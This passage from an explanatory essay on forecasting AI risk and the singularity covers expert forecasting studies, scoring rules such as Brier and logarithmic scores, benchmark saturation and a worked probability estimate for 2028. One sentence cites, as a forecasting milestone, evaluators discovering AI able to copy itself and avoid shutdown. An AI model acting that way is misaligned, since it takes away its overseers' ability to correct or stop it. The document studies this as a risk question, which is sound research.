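For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the result of each would change their forecast of that risk. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But one of the better questions,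 about revenue from deep learning, provided only 1.7% of the information that knowing whether AI causes extinction by 2100 would.

These figures come from very few people, and they measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds. From 2030, researchers can check whether the forecasters actually do. The method is also labor-intensive, with more than twenty interviews for a single topic.

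AI could reduce the work this takes, but it isn't yet very good at picking milestones. Dai and colleagues scored AI models' questions by how far prediction-market prices moved when the answers became known. The best model averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments and 0.129 for the most informative moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing, although newer models now exist.

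### People who disagree about AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

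One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They expected questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress to narrow it even less.

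The institute gives an example of how informative the better questions were for each side:

| | Worried participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the milestone | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Both sets of figures are coherent. For the worried participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The entropy formula gives this participant's milestone about 5% of the value of knowing the final answer, and the skeptic's milestone about 9%. The two groups usually found different questions informative, so evidence that would persuade one group often wouldn't persuade the other.

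The disagreement was mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI able to beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave them more weight. Milestones for automating research may therefore settle one part of a singularity prediction without reducing disagreement about what follows.

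### Training and scoring

Short training can improve forecasts a little. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a module that took less than an hour and taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Over four years of tournaments, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The tournaments covered geopolitical events, most less than a year away, so nobody knows how much the training would help with a singularity forecast.

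To practice, forecasters need a record of their forecasts and the results. With enough entries, they can split the Brier score into measures of calibration error, ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and question difficulty. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, the smaller GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but had a worse Brier score because it separated likely events from unlikely ones less well.

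For very small probabilities, it is also worth calculating the *logarithmic score*, which is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, and stating one's true belief gives the best expected result under both. They differ sharply in how they treat a confident mistake:

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
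|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.4% | 0.992 | 0.00002 | 7.97 | 0.006 |
| 0.04% | 0.999 | almost 0 | 11.29 | 0.0006 |

If transformative AGI arrives by 2043, the 0.4% forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will get a Brier score of 0.992. A forecast ten times lower would score almost the same, because the Brier score can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. In base 2, it rises by 3.3 each time the forecast probability is divided by ten, and it is infinite if an event forecast at 0% happens.

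A forecaster who gives 0.4% instead of 10% to each of a series of unlikely events scores slightly better whenever one doesn't happen. When one does, the loss under the Brier score cancels the gains from about 18 events that didn't happen, and the loss under the logarithmic score cancels the gains from about 32. The logarithmic score is therefore better at exposing people who reach tiny probabilities by multiplying, although a single careless 0% can ruin an excellent record if the event happens.

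The choice of scoring rule also matters for AI forecasters, since developers can use a score as the reward in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that some rewards improved a model mainly by reducing its consistent bias, and others mainly by helping it use relevant information.

### Limits that remain for AGI

If events that a forecaster calls 60% likely happen 70% of the time, it takes about 80 such forecasts to clearly distinguish the gap from chance. A singularity would be only one case, but forecasters can build a record on milestones and benchmark scores. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on AGI.

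A benchmark also becomes a poor milestone when it no longer separates the leading models or when they may have seen its questions during training. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU test of academic knowledge in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Many leading models then scored within a few points of one another, so their scores hardly distinguished them. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, so it may have seen some of the questions during training.

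Forecasts can affect what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, became a target for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction of imminent AGI may attract money that brings AGI closer, or prompt governments to stop it. If a forecast of 70% leads to a ban and AGI doesn't arrive, that doesn't show that 70% was wrong when the forecaster made it. Publishing separate forecasts with and without a slowdown makes such outcomes easier to interpret.

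### A worked forecast for the end of 2028

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster wants a probability for a version of the singularity claim with three parts:

- **A:** AI can do all the research at a leading AI company without human researchers.
- **B:** Over some six-month period, that company's AI progress is at least five times as fast as in 2024.
- **C:** An AI on public sale matches experienced professionals on at least 90% of a published set of office tasks.

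The claim counts as false unless all three happen by December 31, 2028, and METR or a comparable outside evaluator confirms them by March 2029. The figures below are illustrative.

The forecaster's first guess for the whole claim is 25%. Estimating the parts gives 50% for A, 40% for B given A, and 50% for C given both, which multiply to 10%. To explain the gap, the forecaster rereads the reasons for each number and finds three mistakes:

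1. The 25% was really a guess about A and B alone, and left out the office tasks.
2. The 50% for C pictured the AI of 2026. If progress has been five times as fast for six months, C is more likely, so the forecaster raises it to 75%. The product becomes 15%.
3. The 50% for A assumed that nobody would slow AI development. If AI is on course to take over research, the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it in time, so A falls to 40%. The product becomes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 12%.

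A coherence check then shows that the forecaster's separate estimate for C, a 10% chance by the end of 2028, is also wrong. C must be at least as likely as A, B and C all happening, which has a 12% chance. A and B both happen in 16% of futures, and C could also happen in the other 84%. If it has a 5% chance in those futures, its total probability is 12% + 4% = 16%.

Next, the forecaster averages three methods. Laplace's rule gives about 3% for AGI within two years, which serves as a rough base rate for a claim this demanding. Extrapolating the recent acceleration gives 33%. With half the weight on the staged estimate and a quarter on each of the others, the result is:

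0.5 × 12% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.25 × 33% = 15%

The forecaster publishes 15% and chooses a milestone: by the end of June 2027, an outside evaluator reports that a leading company is progressing at least three times as fast as in 2024. This seems 30% likely. The forecaster's first thought is to move to 50% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, but the weighted average of those is 22%, which contradicts the published 15%. After more thought, the forecaster keeps the 15% and settles on 36% and 6%:

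0.3 × 36% + 0.7 × 6% = 15%

This milestone should remove about 16% of the forecaster's uncertainty, according to the entropy formula. If the evaluator reports a threefold speed-up in May 2027, the forecast rises to 36%. News stories repeating the report shouldn't raise it any further. If the evaluator instead reports a speed-up of 2.9 times, the milestone has technically failed, but the forecaster shouldn't drop all the way to 6%. The 6% is an average over every kind of failure, including futures in which progress has slowed, and a near miss leaves the claim much more likely to be true than most other failures do.
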